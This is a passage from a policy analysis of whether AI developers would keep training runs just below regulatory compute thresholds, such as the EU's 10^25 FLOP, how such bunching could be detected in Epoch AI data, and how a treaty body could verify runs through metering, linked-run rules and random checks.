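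The same growth is the main reason to expect few runs near the threshold. If each of a developer's runs is four times as large as the one before, a run of 6 × 10^24 FLOP is followed by one of 2.4 × 10^25, and no run comes close to 10^25. Suppose that the first run to exceed the threshold is equally likely to fall anywhere between one and four times the threshold on a logarithmic scale. The chance that it falls within 16 percent of the threshold is

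ln 1.16 / ln 4 ≈ 11 percent

and the chance that it falls within 62 percent is about 35 percent. If runs grow tenfold each time, the chances are 6 and 21 percent.

These figures are for a preferred run costing $100 million. At the EU threshold, with the cheaper compute in the second table, the chance that a developer stops just below is 27 percent for a $1 million duty and 69 percent for a $10 million one. Large steps between runs therefore make bunching rare if the duty is cheap, but they don't rule it out. If a first-time crossing costs $10 million, most developers approaching 10^25 in the model would stop just below it once.

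AI developers would be unlikely to stay just below the threshold. A developer that wanted a run of twice the EU threshold would lose about $4 million by stopping short. If its next preferred run is four times larger, at eight times the threshold, stopping short would cost it about $108 million. It would probably stop short again only if the duty were extremely burdensome. French firms can stay at 49 employees for years, but an AI developer whose preferred run size grows fourfold a year would probably delay crossing the threshold by one model. A developer with a fixed budget could stay below it for longer, since it may want runs of about the same size for years.

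Meta's Llama 3 405B, an open model from 2024, was trained with far more compute than the threshold. The Austrian regulator estimated its training compute at about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, according to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*. On the assumptions above, a developer that wanted a model of this size would lose roughly $25 million by stopping at 10^25. Meta trained it before the EU duties applied, so its size is not evidence about whether the company would have avoided them.

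Thresholds can also move between the planning of a run and the release of the model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, gives the draft threshold for general-purpose models as 10^22 FLOP, a tenth of the final one. The Commission raised it after deciding that some of the models behind the draft figure were unrepresentative academic and non-profit research projects. A developer that had cut a run to stay below 10^22 would have done so needlessly. The 10^25 threshold could move in either direction. Heim and Koessler see a reason to lower such thresholds as developers learn to train capable models with less compute, and a reason to raise them as cheaper compute brings smaller developers into scope. A lower threshold would cover a developer that had stopped just below the old one.

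### Developers with reasons to declare

Some developers may prefer to take on the duties, just as many UK companies register for VAT voluntarily. A developer might want banks or public bodies to know that it meets the stricter EU duties. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, and a small company might welcome a place on it as proof that its model is among the most advanced. If enough developers thought this way, runs could bunch just above the threshold, though nobody has yet shown that any developer has enlarged a run for this reason.

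The closest evidence concerns a voluntary code of practice, which providers can use to show that they comply with the Act. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the companies that signed it. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. That so many companies accepted the code suggests that they don't regard the duties as ruinous. It is weaker evidence about whether they would have chosen to cross the threshold and take on those duties. The signatories include developers of the largest models, who could not realistically have competed below 10^25 FLOP, and signing is attractive to a company that must comply anyway. The AI Office, the European Commission department that supervises these models, offers particular support to signatories,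 according to the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

Some developers may instead prefer to stay below the threshold. "Systemic risk" is an unflattering label, and a developer that sells small models to cautious customers may want to say that it doesn't apply to its products. Developers can also avoid the EU duties by keeping a model off the EU market, which doesn't change the size of the training run and so produces no bunching.

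Incentives would differ again under a treaty like MIRI's draft. Declaring a run would bring monitoring by an international body and no obvious commercial benefit, so few developers would declare runs voluntarily. But developers with the largest budgets would gain nothing by stopping at the declaration threshold of 10^22 FLOP when the treaty allowed runs a hundred times larger. They would train as close to the cap as they could, so any bunching just below the threshold would come from small developers and from anyone with a reason to hide.

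### What counts as training compute

Developers can stay below a threshold by stopping a run early, but unsettled counting rules also leave them room to choose which compute to report. The EU has had fairly detailed rules since 2025. In general, the European Commission wants providers to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, including compute used for fine-tuning and for generating private synthetic data (training material produced by a model). If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. Compute for safety tests doesn't count, nor does compute for research experiments that contribute to the model only through what staff learned from them.

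The Commission counts everything a provider does to a model after the main run begins, including updates after release, as part of the same model. A developer that wants to stay below 10^25 FLOP must therefore leave room for later work. If it expects fine-tuning to add 14 percent, Heim and Koessler's upper figure, it has to stop the main run at about 8.8 × 10^24. The 14 percent figure dates from 2024, and newer models that rely heavily on reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, probably need more room. Because developers would leave different amounts of room, bunching in the main runs could be spread over a range below the threshold even if every developer aimed for a total of exactly 10^25.

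Providers may use any estimation method they believe is accurate to within 30 percent of the figure they report. If a provider honestly estimates 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the true value could be anywhere from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25. This allowance is reasonable for an estimate made before training, but it is wider than the 16 percent range in which a $1 million duty would affect a $100 million run. Providers must document their assumptions, so the Commission can at least ask how they reached a number close to the threshold.

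Heim and Koessler recommend the counting guidance of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, and think its exact details aren't critical because the compute used in training runs grows fourfold a year. That is true for a typical frontier model, since a 20 percent difference in the count doesn't change whether a run of 8 × 10^25 FLOP is covered. But developers who might bunch are close to the threshold, and for a run of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP the same difference determines whether they have to declare it.

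Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, object that the Forum's guidance would let developers leave out substantial parts of their work. They propose that a developer count all the compute it spends on a project, including on abandoned versions of the model. It could leave out only openly available resources that others produced, and work done solely to reduce risks to society, because counting safety work would give developers a reason to do less of it. The EU rules are narrower in some respects, for example in how they treat compute spent on other models that help train the final one.

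The other principles concern enforcement. Developers could estimate figures they can't measure exactly, but they would have to justify each estimate and exclusion in an itemised report that an auditor could check. Regulators would update the rules regularly, perhaps every three or six months, to keep up with the technology. However, a developer planning a run a year ahead would face several changes of definition before the run finished.

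Casper and colleagues also recommend separate thresholds for compute and for cost, either of which would trigger the duties, so a developer would have to stay below both to avoid them. A developer can lower one by raising the other, for instance by paying people to write training data instead of generating it by computer. Pistillo and colleagues report that the final version of California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, covered a new model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Under such a rule, a developer can avoid the duties by staying below just one of the two figures.

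## Could bunching of AI training runs be seen in the data that exist?

Bunching probably could not be seen in the data that exist. The public data cover too few large training runs, and most estimates of their size are too rough to show which side of a threshold a run was on. Nobody appears to have published a test for bunching at either 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP.

### The database and the forecasts

The fullest public record of training runs is the database of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Its staff collect models from papers, press releases and a weekly automated search. The database covers 3,731 models but includes training compute for only 1,429 of them, or 38 percent.

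A separate list from about mid-2025, just before the EU duties began, contains 33 models that Epoch AI believes used at least 10^25 FLOP, with compute figures for 25 of them. Two of these, xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10^26), are above 10^26. The table sorts the other 23 into ten equal bins on a logarithmic scale, so the top of each bin is about 26 percent above its bottom.

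| Training compute (10^25 FLOP) | Models | Labelled "high-precision" |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00–1.26 | 6 | 3 |
| 1.26–1.58 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.58–2.00 | 3 | 1 |
| 2.00–2.51 | 4 | 1 |
| 2.51–3.16 | 1 | 1 |
| 3.16–3.98 | 5 | 1 |
| 3.98–5.01 | 2 | 0 |
| 5.01–6.31 | 1 | 1 |
| 6.31–7.94 | 1 | 0 |
| 7.94–10.0 | 0 | 0 |

Developers avoiding the EU threshold would keep their models just below 10^25 FLOP, but the list leaves out models below that amount. The six models in the first bin are at or above the threshold, and one of them is there only because of an assumption. Inflection, a US company, reported that its Inflection-2.5 used 40 percent of the compute of GPT-4, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. But the analysts recorded 1.0 × 10^25 because the model outperformed Inflection-2, for which the company had reported that amount.

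Some models fall just short of the threshold. In explaining its method, Epoch AI mentions Meta's Llama-3 70B and Movie Gen, the Chinese model Yi Lightning, and Qwen-2.5 72B, at 7.9 × 10^24. It also names 22 models that it thinks are below 10^25, though it cannot rule out that they are above it. These examples don't show whether models just below the threshold are unusually common.

A better test would compare the sizes of runs before and after December 2023, when EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act. The list has no release dates, but an analyst could probably make this comparison with the full database, which dates nearly every model. A copy on DataHub from March 2026 also has fields for lower and upper bounds on compute and for models that may exceed 10^25.

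There would be almost no data for the "before" column, though. GPT-4, released in March 2023, seems to have been the first model above 10^25 FLOP, which means few developers could have trained anything close to the threshold before the agreement. More runs would have appeared just below 10^25 after 2023 even without the Act, because runs were getting larger.

The data could also be compared with forecasts. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, expect 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26 (90 percent intervals, with medians of 165 and 81). They expect the total compute available for AI to grow about fourfold a year. They assigned 30 to 40 percent of that total to training released models, then divided this share among models of different sizes according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023.

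Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. The 2030 figure is 61 in its conservative scenario and 528 in its aggressive one.

Neither forecast allows for developers changing their plans because of a rule, so both are in effect rough counterfactual distributions. Kumar and Manning acknowledge that regulation could make covered models less attractive to release, in which case their numbers would be too high. But their forecast range, 103 to 306 models, is too wide to show whether ten developers had each kept a run below 10^25.

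Coverage is also worse for smaller runs. In 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP. Only 84 had a specific compute estimate and met its criteria for notable models, such as wide use or a high training cost. The gaps would be larger at 10^22 FLOP, the declaration threshold in MIRI's draft treaty. Models that developers never reveal are missing at every size.

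### How outsiders estimate training compute

If a developer publishes its training compute, Epoch AI's analysts record that figure. Otherwise they estimate it with the two methods that the EU offers to providers, which are counting operations or multiplying chips, time, speed and utilisation. They prefer to count operations, because utilisation usually has to be guessed. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives 30 to 50 percent as the typical range of utilisation for large runs, and the database has an actual utilisation figure for only 63 models.

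Epoch AI works out the compute for Meta's Llama 2 70B both ways. Meta reported 1.72 million chip-hours, on chips with a peak speed of 312 trillion operations a second. At 40 percent utilisation, that comes to 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP. The model has 70 billion parameters and Meta trained it on 2 trillion tokens, so counting operations gives

6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion = 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP

The second figure is 9 percent higher, even though this model is one of the best documented in the database. If a developer cut a run by 10 percent to get below 10^25, the change would be about as large as the difference between the two figures.

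For many closed models, the developer discloses neither the chips nor the data. The analysts infer compute from benchmark scores, which tend to rise with compute. For each benchmark, they fit a curve to models whose compute they know and use it to estimate the closed model's compute from its score. They then take the median of these estimates.

They tested this method by leaving out models whose training compute was known and estimating it from the remaining models. On average the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2. Two of the test models had used a little less than the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but both estimates were above it. Qwen-2.5 72B had used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP and was estimated at 1.5 × 10^25, and a Llama-3 model had used 6.3 × 10^24 and was estimated at 2.0 × 10^25. If their developers had kept the details secret, an outsider relying on benchmarks would have wrongly placed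 both models above the threshold.

Epoch AI labels each record by its uncertainty. A "confident" value should be within a factor of 3 of the truth nine times out of ten, a "likely" one within a factor of 10 and a "speculative" one within a factor of about 31. A confident estimate of 10^25 therefore has a 90 percent range of 3.3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^25. By comparison, the European Commission expects a provider's own estimate to be accurate to within 30 percent.

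The database and the law also count compute slightly differently. Under the EU rules, the compute used for fine-tuning and for generating private synthetic data counts towards the total. Epoch AI records fine-tuning compute for only 260 models. A main run of 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore be correctly recorded as below the threshold while the model was legally above it.

### No estimates for the closed models of 2026

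There seem to be no published estimates of training compute for closed frontier models released in 2026, only guesses about related quantities. One commenter on the forum post *My picture of the present in AI* suggests that Anthropic's Claude Mythos has about 10 trillion parameters, based on the memory of the chips it might run on. Perhaps 800 billion of these would be active for any one token, and only active parameters count in the formula for training compute.

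Even if that guess is right, the compute also depends on the number of training tokens, which Anthropic hasn't disclosed. With 15 trillion tokens, the main run would have taken 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP, below the US states' threshold of 10^26. With 100 trillion, it would have taken 4.8 × 10^26, well above it.

Newer data on computing capacity don't fill this gap. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes estimates of the compute that five leading developers use for research, training and running their models. These are company totals, and the final training run can be a small part of them. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments.

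### How many runs a test would need

Even with exact sizes, there may be too few runs for a test. Kumar and Manning expect 14 to 16 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest run. Suppose that 15 runs a year are spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, over a factor of ten around the threshold. A bin one tenth as wide, from 7.9 × 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP, then contains 1.5 runs on average. If runs arrive independently, the chance of finding five or more there without any bunching is

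1 − e^−1.5 × (1 + 1.5 + 1.5²/2 + 1.5³/6 + 1.5⁴/24) ≈ 0.02

The probability of seeing four or more by chance is about 7 percent, which is above the usual 5 percent cutoff, so an analyst would need to see at least five to consider chance an unlikely explanation.

If bunching raised the expected number by 45 percent, the highest estimate for US mergers, the average would become 2.2, and the count would reach five in only about 7 percent of years. The table repeats the calculation for larger numbers of runs.

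| Runs within a factor of ten | Expected in the bin without bunching | Count needed | Chance of detecting a 45% excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (one year near the largest run) | 1.5 | 5 | 7% |
| 23 (Epoch AI's list, mid-2025) | 2.3 | 6 | 12% |
| 84 (forecast total by the end of 2028) | 8.4 | 14 | 34% |
| 350 | 35 | 46 | just under 80% |

The third row uses the difference between Kumar and Manning's two medians, 165 and 81, as a rough count of all models between 10^25 and 10^26. Researchers usually want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect, which here requires an expected count of about 35 runs, or about 23 times the number in one year.

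AI developers might bunch much more heavily than merging companies because they can easily adjust the size of a run. In the earlier model, a duty costing $10 million led developers to cut runs planned at up to 2.6 times the EU threshold. That range covers about four bins, so about six extra runs a year would land just below 10^25, raising the expected count there from 1.5 to 7.7. Five or more would then appear in 88 percent of years, compared with 35 percent under a $1 million duty. The 88 percent figure is a best case for detection because it assumes that every developer faces the full cost of a first crossing. Still, analysts who knew the true sizes could detect heavy bunching within a year or two.

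Errors in the estimates make bunching much harder to see. If estimates can be off by a factor of two in either direction, runs of 10^25 FLOP may appear anywhere from 5 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^25. This range covers about six bins, so the six extra runs add only about one to each, and half of them appear above the threshold. The chance of seeing five or more runs just below the threshold drops from 88 percent to at most 11 percent.

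Alvero's fuzzy bunching method works with noisy size measurements, but only if the errors average zero. Five of the seven trial estimates that Epoch AI made from benchmark scores were too high. Seven estimates are too few to prove a bias, but an analyst couldn't safely assume there is none.

A researcher could restrict the test to well-documented models, but only 8 of the 23 models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP have high-precision compute figures, and developers that publish their training details may behave differently from those that don't. Epoch AI's *Tracking large-scale AI models* found in an earlier count that most models with downloadable weights were trained with between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP, far below the EU threshold.

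### Clusters that have nothing to do with the law

If a cluster did appear just below 10^25 FLOP, avoidance would be only one of several explanations. Another is that budgets are often round numbers. On the assumptions used earlier, an H100 chip costs $2 an hour and does useful work half the time, so $10 million buys 5 million chip-hours, or 8.9 × 10^24 FLOP. A developer that had never heard of the AI Act could end up 11 percent below its threshold by budgeting $10 million for compute. A budget of $100 million would buy 8.9 × 10^25 FLOP, just below the American threshold.

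Training runs of similar length on similar numbers of chips also end up at similar sizes. Epoch AI treats about 100 days as typical for the largest runs, partly because competition pushes developers to release models often. Two developers that each used 2,340 H100s for 100 days would both reach almost exactly 10^25 FLOP.

Training runs can also cluster because developers converge on the same recipe. No law sets a threshold at 3 × 10^24 FLOP, but a commenter on the forum post *How to update if pre-training is dead* estimates that two Chinese models from different companies, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Kimi K2, each used about that much compute and 15 trillion tokens in their main runs.

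Estimating compute from benchmark scores can create clusters, because models with similar scores get similar estimates. In the first table, five models fall between 3.16 and 3.98 × 10^25 FLOP, another range without a legal threshold. The analysts inferred the compute for three of them, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GLM-4-Plus, from benchmark scores, so the actual compute for these models may have differed more than the estimates do.

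The most important innocent reason is probably a change in how developers train. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) describes a shift from pre-training, the main run in which a model learns from a huge body of text, towards post-training, the later stages that refine its behaviour. Until 2024, most developers of language models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New techniques for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, then made extra post-training much more useful. By a rough estimate, these techniques let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute.

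According to Epoch AI, OpenAI applied these techniques to a model smaller than GPT-4.5 because scaling them up on a larger one would have taken too much time and too many experiments. OpenAI was also under commercial pressure. Josh You, an Epoch AI analyst quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, believes the company thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than one of Anthropic's smaller models. GPT-5 therefore very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, even though OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

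A shift like this could take a developer below a legal threshold by accident. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 took 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP to train. A tenfold cut from that size would bring a developer to 6.4 × 10^24, under the EU threshold. This example is not an estimate for GPT-5, whose exact compute is uncertain. Epoch AI's analysts expected training compute to start growing again with GPT-6, but without estimates for the models of 2026, outsiders can't check whether it has.

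Changes over time might help separate some of these explanations. If the price of chips fell from $2 to $1.50 an hour, a $10 million budget would buy 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and a cluster caused by round budgets would move above the EU threshold. A cluster caused by the law would stay just below the threshold, but so would one caused by developers who aim for a round 10^25 and fall slightly short. An analyst would therefore also have to look for a similar cluster just below 10^24, where no law now in force has a threshold.

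## What would bunching of AI runs reveal, and how could a treaty body respond?

Bunching of AI runs would reveal that some developers were avoiding a declaration, but not which ones. To learn how they did it, a treaty body would need measurements of runs below the threshold, which developers don't have to declare.

### What declarations leave out

A treaty body that relies on declarations would learn only about training runs above its threshold. It could see the missing mass just above the threshold in its own files, but would need other data to see the excess mass just below it. The US antitrust agencies have the same problem with mergers, so economists had to look for the spike below the HSR threshold in databases of announced deals.

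Suppose a treaty adopts the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and that without the threshold developers would train 12 models in each bin of the logarithmic scale used earlier, which has ten bins per factor of ten. (The counts are invented, and 12 runs per bin would take years to accumulate.) The treaty body receives only 4 declarations for the bin just above the threshold, from 10^25 to 1.26 × 10^25 FLOP, but 12 for each higher bin. A count of 4 or fewer would occur by chance less than 1 percent of the time, so about 8 declarations seem to be missing.

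The missing developers may have trained smaller models, or trained models of the planned size and told nobody. The table shows what the body would find in each case if it also had the developers' own figures for smaller runs and measurements from a third party, such as a cloud provider that rents out the chips. "Just below" means 7.9 × 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP.

| Explanation | Just below, developers' figures | Just below, measured independently | Just above, measured independently | Other sign |
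|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real reduction | 20 | 20 | 4 | Pattern starts with the rule |
| Under-counting | 20 | 12 | 12 | |
| Splitting each run in two | 12 | 12 | 4 | 16 extra runs at about half the threshold, linked in pairs |
| Coincidence | 20 | 20 | 4 | Same pattern before the rule, or at placebo thresholds |
| Undeclared runs | 12 | 12 | 12, or 4 if the chips are hidden | |

If a developer really made a run smaller, independent measurement will confirm its size. In that case the treaty has reduced compute, but not necessarily capability. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can be equivalent to a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. At those rates, a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and then improved could match an unimproved model trained with 4.5 × 10^25 to 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP.

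If developers under-count, their reported figures will bunch just below the threshold, but independent measurements won't. French tax returns and payroll records differed in this way. A single mismatch proves little, because a provider's total for a customer also includes failed experiments that the rule may not count. The treaty body would have to compare mismatches across runs of different sizes. If measured compute is usually 1.5 times the developer's figure, but twice the figure for runs reported just below the threshold, under-counting is the likely reason.

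The omissions can be large. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported direct development costs of less than $6 million for its V3 model, but according to Casper and colleagues, this left out the cost of training a more powerful model that DeepSeek used to teach V3.

Splitting a run leaves a gap above the threshold but no spike just below it. For example, a run planned at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP becomes two of 5.5 × 10^24. A link between the runs reveals the split. The second run may start from the parameters the first produced, or both may use the same code, data and staff.

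The number of training runs just below a reporting threshold can be the same whether developers shrank their runs because of the rule or the runs are that size by coincidence. Only a comparison with other times or thresholds can distinguish the two. A cluster caused by the rule should appear only after the rule is introduced, and should move if the treaty body moves the threshold.

### Where the other measurements could come from

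*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that existing compute rules include no independent technical way to check reported compute or find undisclosed runs.

Cloud providers could supply some of the missing data. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that they calculate each customer's compute with the hardware formula the EU offers developers. They would check the total against billed chip-hours and report it twice a year to the US export-control agency or accredited auditors. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would also have providers verify large customers' identities, as banks do, and let regulators inspect the usage logs.

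Cloud billing records alone would be too imprecise to show whether a run crossed a threshold. On Nvidia H100 chips, 234,000 chip-days amount to 10^25 FLOP at 50 percent utilisation but 6 × 10^24 at 30 percent. The records also leave out developers that own their chips.

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would require each country to register every cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s and update the register at least every 90 days. The register would show how large a run an operator could complete, but not what the operator trained. It would also miss many runs near the draft's own declaration threshold of 10^22 FLOP, because 16 H100s need not be registered and can reach that amount in about a week. The draft leaves this gap since the same chips would need two years to reach its cap of 10^24 FLOP.

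Other proposals leave gaps of different sizes between their thresholds for clusters and for training runs. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which give figures. Two of these four start oversight of training runs at 10^25 FLOP and cap them at 10^27, but one starts oversight of clusters at 10^17 operations per second and the other at 10^18. A cluster just under the lower threshold would need more than three years at full speed to reach 10^25 FLOP. One just under the higher threshold would need less than four months, so a developer could pass the training threshold on unmonitored chips.

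### Why a cluster cannot convict one developer

Suppose the treaty body obtains independent measurements and finds 20 runs just below the threshold, where it would expect 12 without the rule. Eight of the 20 are excess, so a run picked at random from them has a 40 percent chance of being there because of the rule. If the body penalised all 20 developers, it would punish 12 whose runs would have been that size anyway.

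The 40 percent is uncertain because nobody observes the expected count. The chance would be 25 percent if the expected count were 15, and 55 percent if it were 9. Some of the eight may have done nothing wrong, since a developer that trains a smaller model to avoid declaring it has complied with the treaty, much as a buyer who really pays less has complied with the HSR Act.

Evidence about a particular run can raise the probability that it was below the threshold because of the rule. Developers usually plan training schedules in advance, so a run that stopped abruptly before its planned end would be suspicious. Suppose, again with invented rates, that 60 percent of the eight runs there because of the rule stopped this way, as did 10 percent of the other twelve. The body would then expect about 4.8 abrupt stops from the first group and 1.2 from the second, so a run that stopped this way would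 have an 80 percent chance of being there because of the rule. The body would still need to know whether the developer had trained a smaller model or continued the run under another name.

The cluster is better evidence about the duty than about any developer. If developers really shrank their runs, 8 more runs than the 12 expected means that they cut runs they had planned at up to about 17 percent above the threshold. With $11 million of compute for a run at the EU threshold, the earlier model of a developer's costs implies that avoiding the duty is worth about $150,000. This estimate is rough, since an expected count of 15 gives about $35,000 and one of 9 gives about $540,000. If developers had instead under-counted their compute, the excess would reveal almost nothing about the cost of the duty, as in the French case.

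### Soviet nuclear tests near 150 kilotons

Arms control offers a precedent for bunching at a treaty limit. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 prohibited US and Soviet nuclear tests above 150 kilotons. This was a cap, so honest parties could be expected to test just below it. *Yields of Soviet underground nuclear explosions from seismic surface waves* examined tests from 1976 to 1982 and found that the seven largest were nearly identical in size and close to the limit.

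Some Americans saw violations instead. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* criticized the Carter administration for lowering its estimates in 1977 by correcting for geology, and claimed that Soviet tests soon appeared to exceed the limit by roughly a factor of two again. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, concluded that the accusations were wrong because analysts had overestimated the Soviet tests by not properly allowing for differences between the two countries' test sites.

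The size of that error follows from figures that Sykes (1991), in *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR*, gives for the main Soviet site. An explosion there sends stronger waves to distant stations than an equal explosion in Nevada, by 0.3 to 0.5 units of magnitude. His formula is

magnitude = 4.48 + 0.79 × log(yield in kilotons)

An analyst who ignores a difference of 0.3 therefore overestimates the yield by a factor of 10^(0.3/0.79), or about 2.4, so a lawful 150-kiloton test looks like one of 360 kilotons.

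An AI treaty body could make the same kind of mistake with utilisation. If it assumed 50 percent when the chips achieved 40, a cluster of compliant runs at 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP would appear to be at 1.2 × 10^25, and all their developers would look like violators.

In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union let each other measure a nuclear explosion on site. Sykes cites a press report that American and Soviet instruments measured the Soviet explosion at 115 and 122 kilotons, a difference of about 6 percent. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *TTBT Fact Sheet* (2017) credits the success of these experiments with the treaty's ratification in 1990. The verification protocol also provided for seismic monitoring of every test planned above 50 kilotons, a third of the limit, so each side would have data on tests well below it.

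Monitoring of nuclear tests remained politically disputed even as instruments improved. Van der Vink and Paine describe how opponents of a test ban misrepresented the uncertainty in US monitoring as a fatal flaw in seismic methods. A body that measured AI training runs could make such misrepresentation harder by publishing its margin of error before any dispute arose.

### Independent metering

Metering by someone other than the developer is probably the most useful response, because it distinguishes real reductions from false figures, as payroll records did in France.

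MIRI's draft lists several methods for verifying registered clusters, including on-site inspections, measurements of power and network traffic, and reruns of declared work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also proposes partial reruns, in which a verifier repeats some of the computation to check the operator's account of it. Repeating 1 percent of a 10^25 FLOP run would cost about $110,000 in compute at the prices assumed earlier.

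A rerun can confirm the work a developer declared, but it can't uncover work on other chips, so metering depends on a complete register of chips. Metering also requires developers to give outsiders some access to valuable code and data. For commercial rivals, or for the United States and China, granting that access may be a greater obstacle than the cost.

### Adding linked runs together

Metering each run accurately would not expose a run that had been split, because each part really is small. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) compares spreading a training run across several cloud providers to structuring cash deposits. It calls for a system that would let providers share customer information without exposing trade secrets or breaking antitrust law. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* also says a shared platform is likely to be necessary.

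The body would also need a rule for which runs to add together. If the rule worked like the HSR rule on earlier shareholdings, the body would not have to prove intent. Casper and colleagues suggest treating companies in a formal partnership as one developer. They also suggest that a developer may have to count the compute used to train a model it openly released within, for example, the six months before a project began. Otherwise a developer could train a model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, publish it, download it again and train it with another 6 × 10^24, and neither run would reach 10^25.

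If a broader rule counted the compute behind every open model, a university that made small changes to someone else's model could have to declare a run worth millions of dollars. A narrow rule avoids this but misses informal cooperation. Splitting runs may also become easier. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that progress in distributed training could let developers combine small clusters for large runs, which weakens the case for excluding such clusters from monitoring.

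### An anti-avoidance rule for runs

MIRI's draft bars countries from breaking up, concealing or reassigning chips so that a cluster no longer has to be registered. Its article on training has no matching rule for runs.

A treaty body could follow section 801.90 of the HSR regulations and disregard any arrangement that a developer adopted to avoid declaring a training run. This idea is an inference from merger law and would share that law's weaknesses. The rule should not apply to a developer that really trained a smaller model, so it would mainly help against developers that split a run in ways the rules for linked runs did not anticipate.

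It would also be harder to enforce than the HSR rule. The case against Edwards relied on internal messages, but MIRI's treaty body could not search a company's emails on suspicion. A challenge inspection would need credible information about dangerous activity and the consent of every Executive Council member, initially the United States and China. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year. National authorities would do most of the investigating, and some might not want to expose their own companies.

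### Random checks below the threshold

A treaty body could use a cluster to decide which runs to check. If it examined 5 of the 20 runs just below the threshold, it would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of the 8 that were there because of the rule. If only 2 of the 20 developers had under-counted, the chance of including at least one of them would fall to 45 percent, so finding no under-counting in five checks would be only weak evidence that there was none.

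Inspectors can also check chips at random. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) analyses a scheme in which firmware on each chip periodically records a snapshot of the training work for inspectors to examine. If a run uses 2,340 of a country's one million chips for 100 days, and an inspector samples 1,000 of the million, the chance of picking at least one chip from that run is about 90 percent. The paper proves that a developer can't lower its chance of detection by using more chips for less time, because the same total chip time produces the same number of snapshots, spread over more chips that the inspector might pick.

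A snapshot shows that a run took place, but an inspector would still have to add up the compute to tell whether the run stopped at 9 × 10^24 FLOP or 1.1 × 10^25. Random checks would also burden small developers by undoing part of their exemption. MIRI's draft lets them train below 10^22 FLOP without oversight or approval, so a treaty based on it would need a new provision for checks there.

### Lighter duties

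Lowering the cost of a declaration reduces the reason to avoid one. The 2018 change to US bank rules is clearer evidence of this than the French PACTE reform.

MIRI's draft would place heavy requirements on training runs above 10^22 FLOP. Before starting one, the developer would have to provide all its training code and data and get written approval from US and Chinese inspectors at the site. It could use only approved training techniques. The treaty body could offer a presumption of approval for activities it considered safe, such as work on medical technology or self-driving vehicles. It might go further and ask for only a short notice at 10^22 FLOP, with approval required from 10^23, though the draft doesn't propose this.

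Even a short notice would cause some bunching at such a low threshold. In the earlier model, a form that took $1,000 worth of staff time would lead developers to shrink runs planned at up to 45 percent above 10^22 FLOP. Lighter duties would also give the body less information. The draft relies on monitored runs to reveal improvements in training methods, and a notice without code would not reveal them.

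The case for a light first step is stronger at higher thresholds. Heim and Koessler, like Pistillo and colleagues, regard a compute threshold as a first filter that should trigger closer scrutiny. Heim and Koessler would then use tests of the model's capabilities to decide which safeguards the developer needs. A developer with a harmless model would therefore have less to gain by staying below the threshold.

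### A threshold that moves

Moving the threshold makes aiming just below it riskier. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the treaty body could change a compute threshold immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. A sudden cut would catch developers that had stopped just short of the old threshold, but also those halfway through a run they had planned in good faith as exempt.

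Announcing changes to the threshold would avoid this problem but would not end bunching. AI developers could aim just below each new figure, as some merging companies apparently did when the HSR threshold changed.

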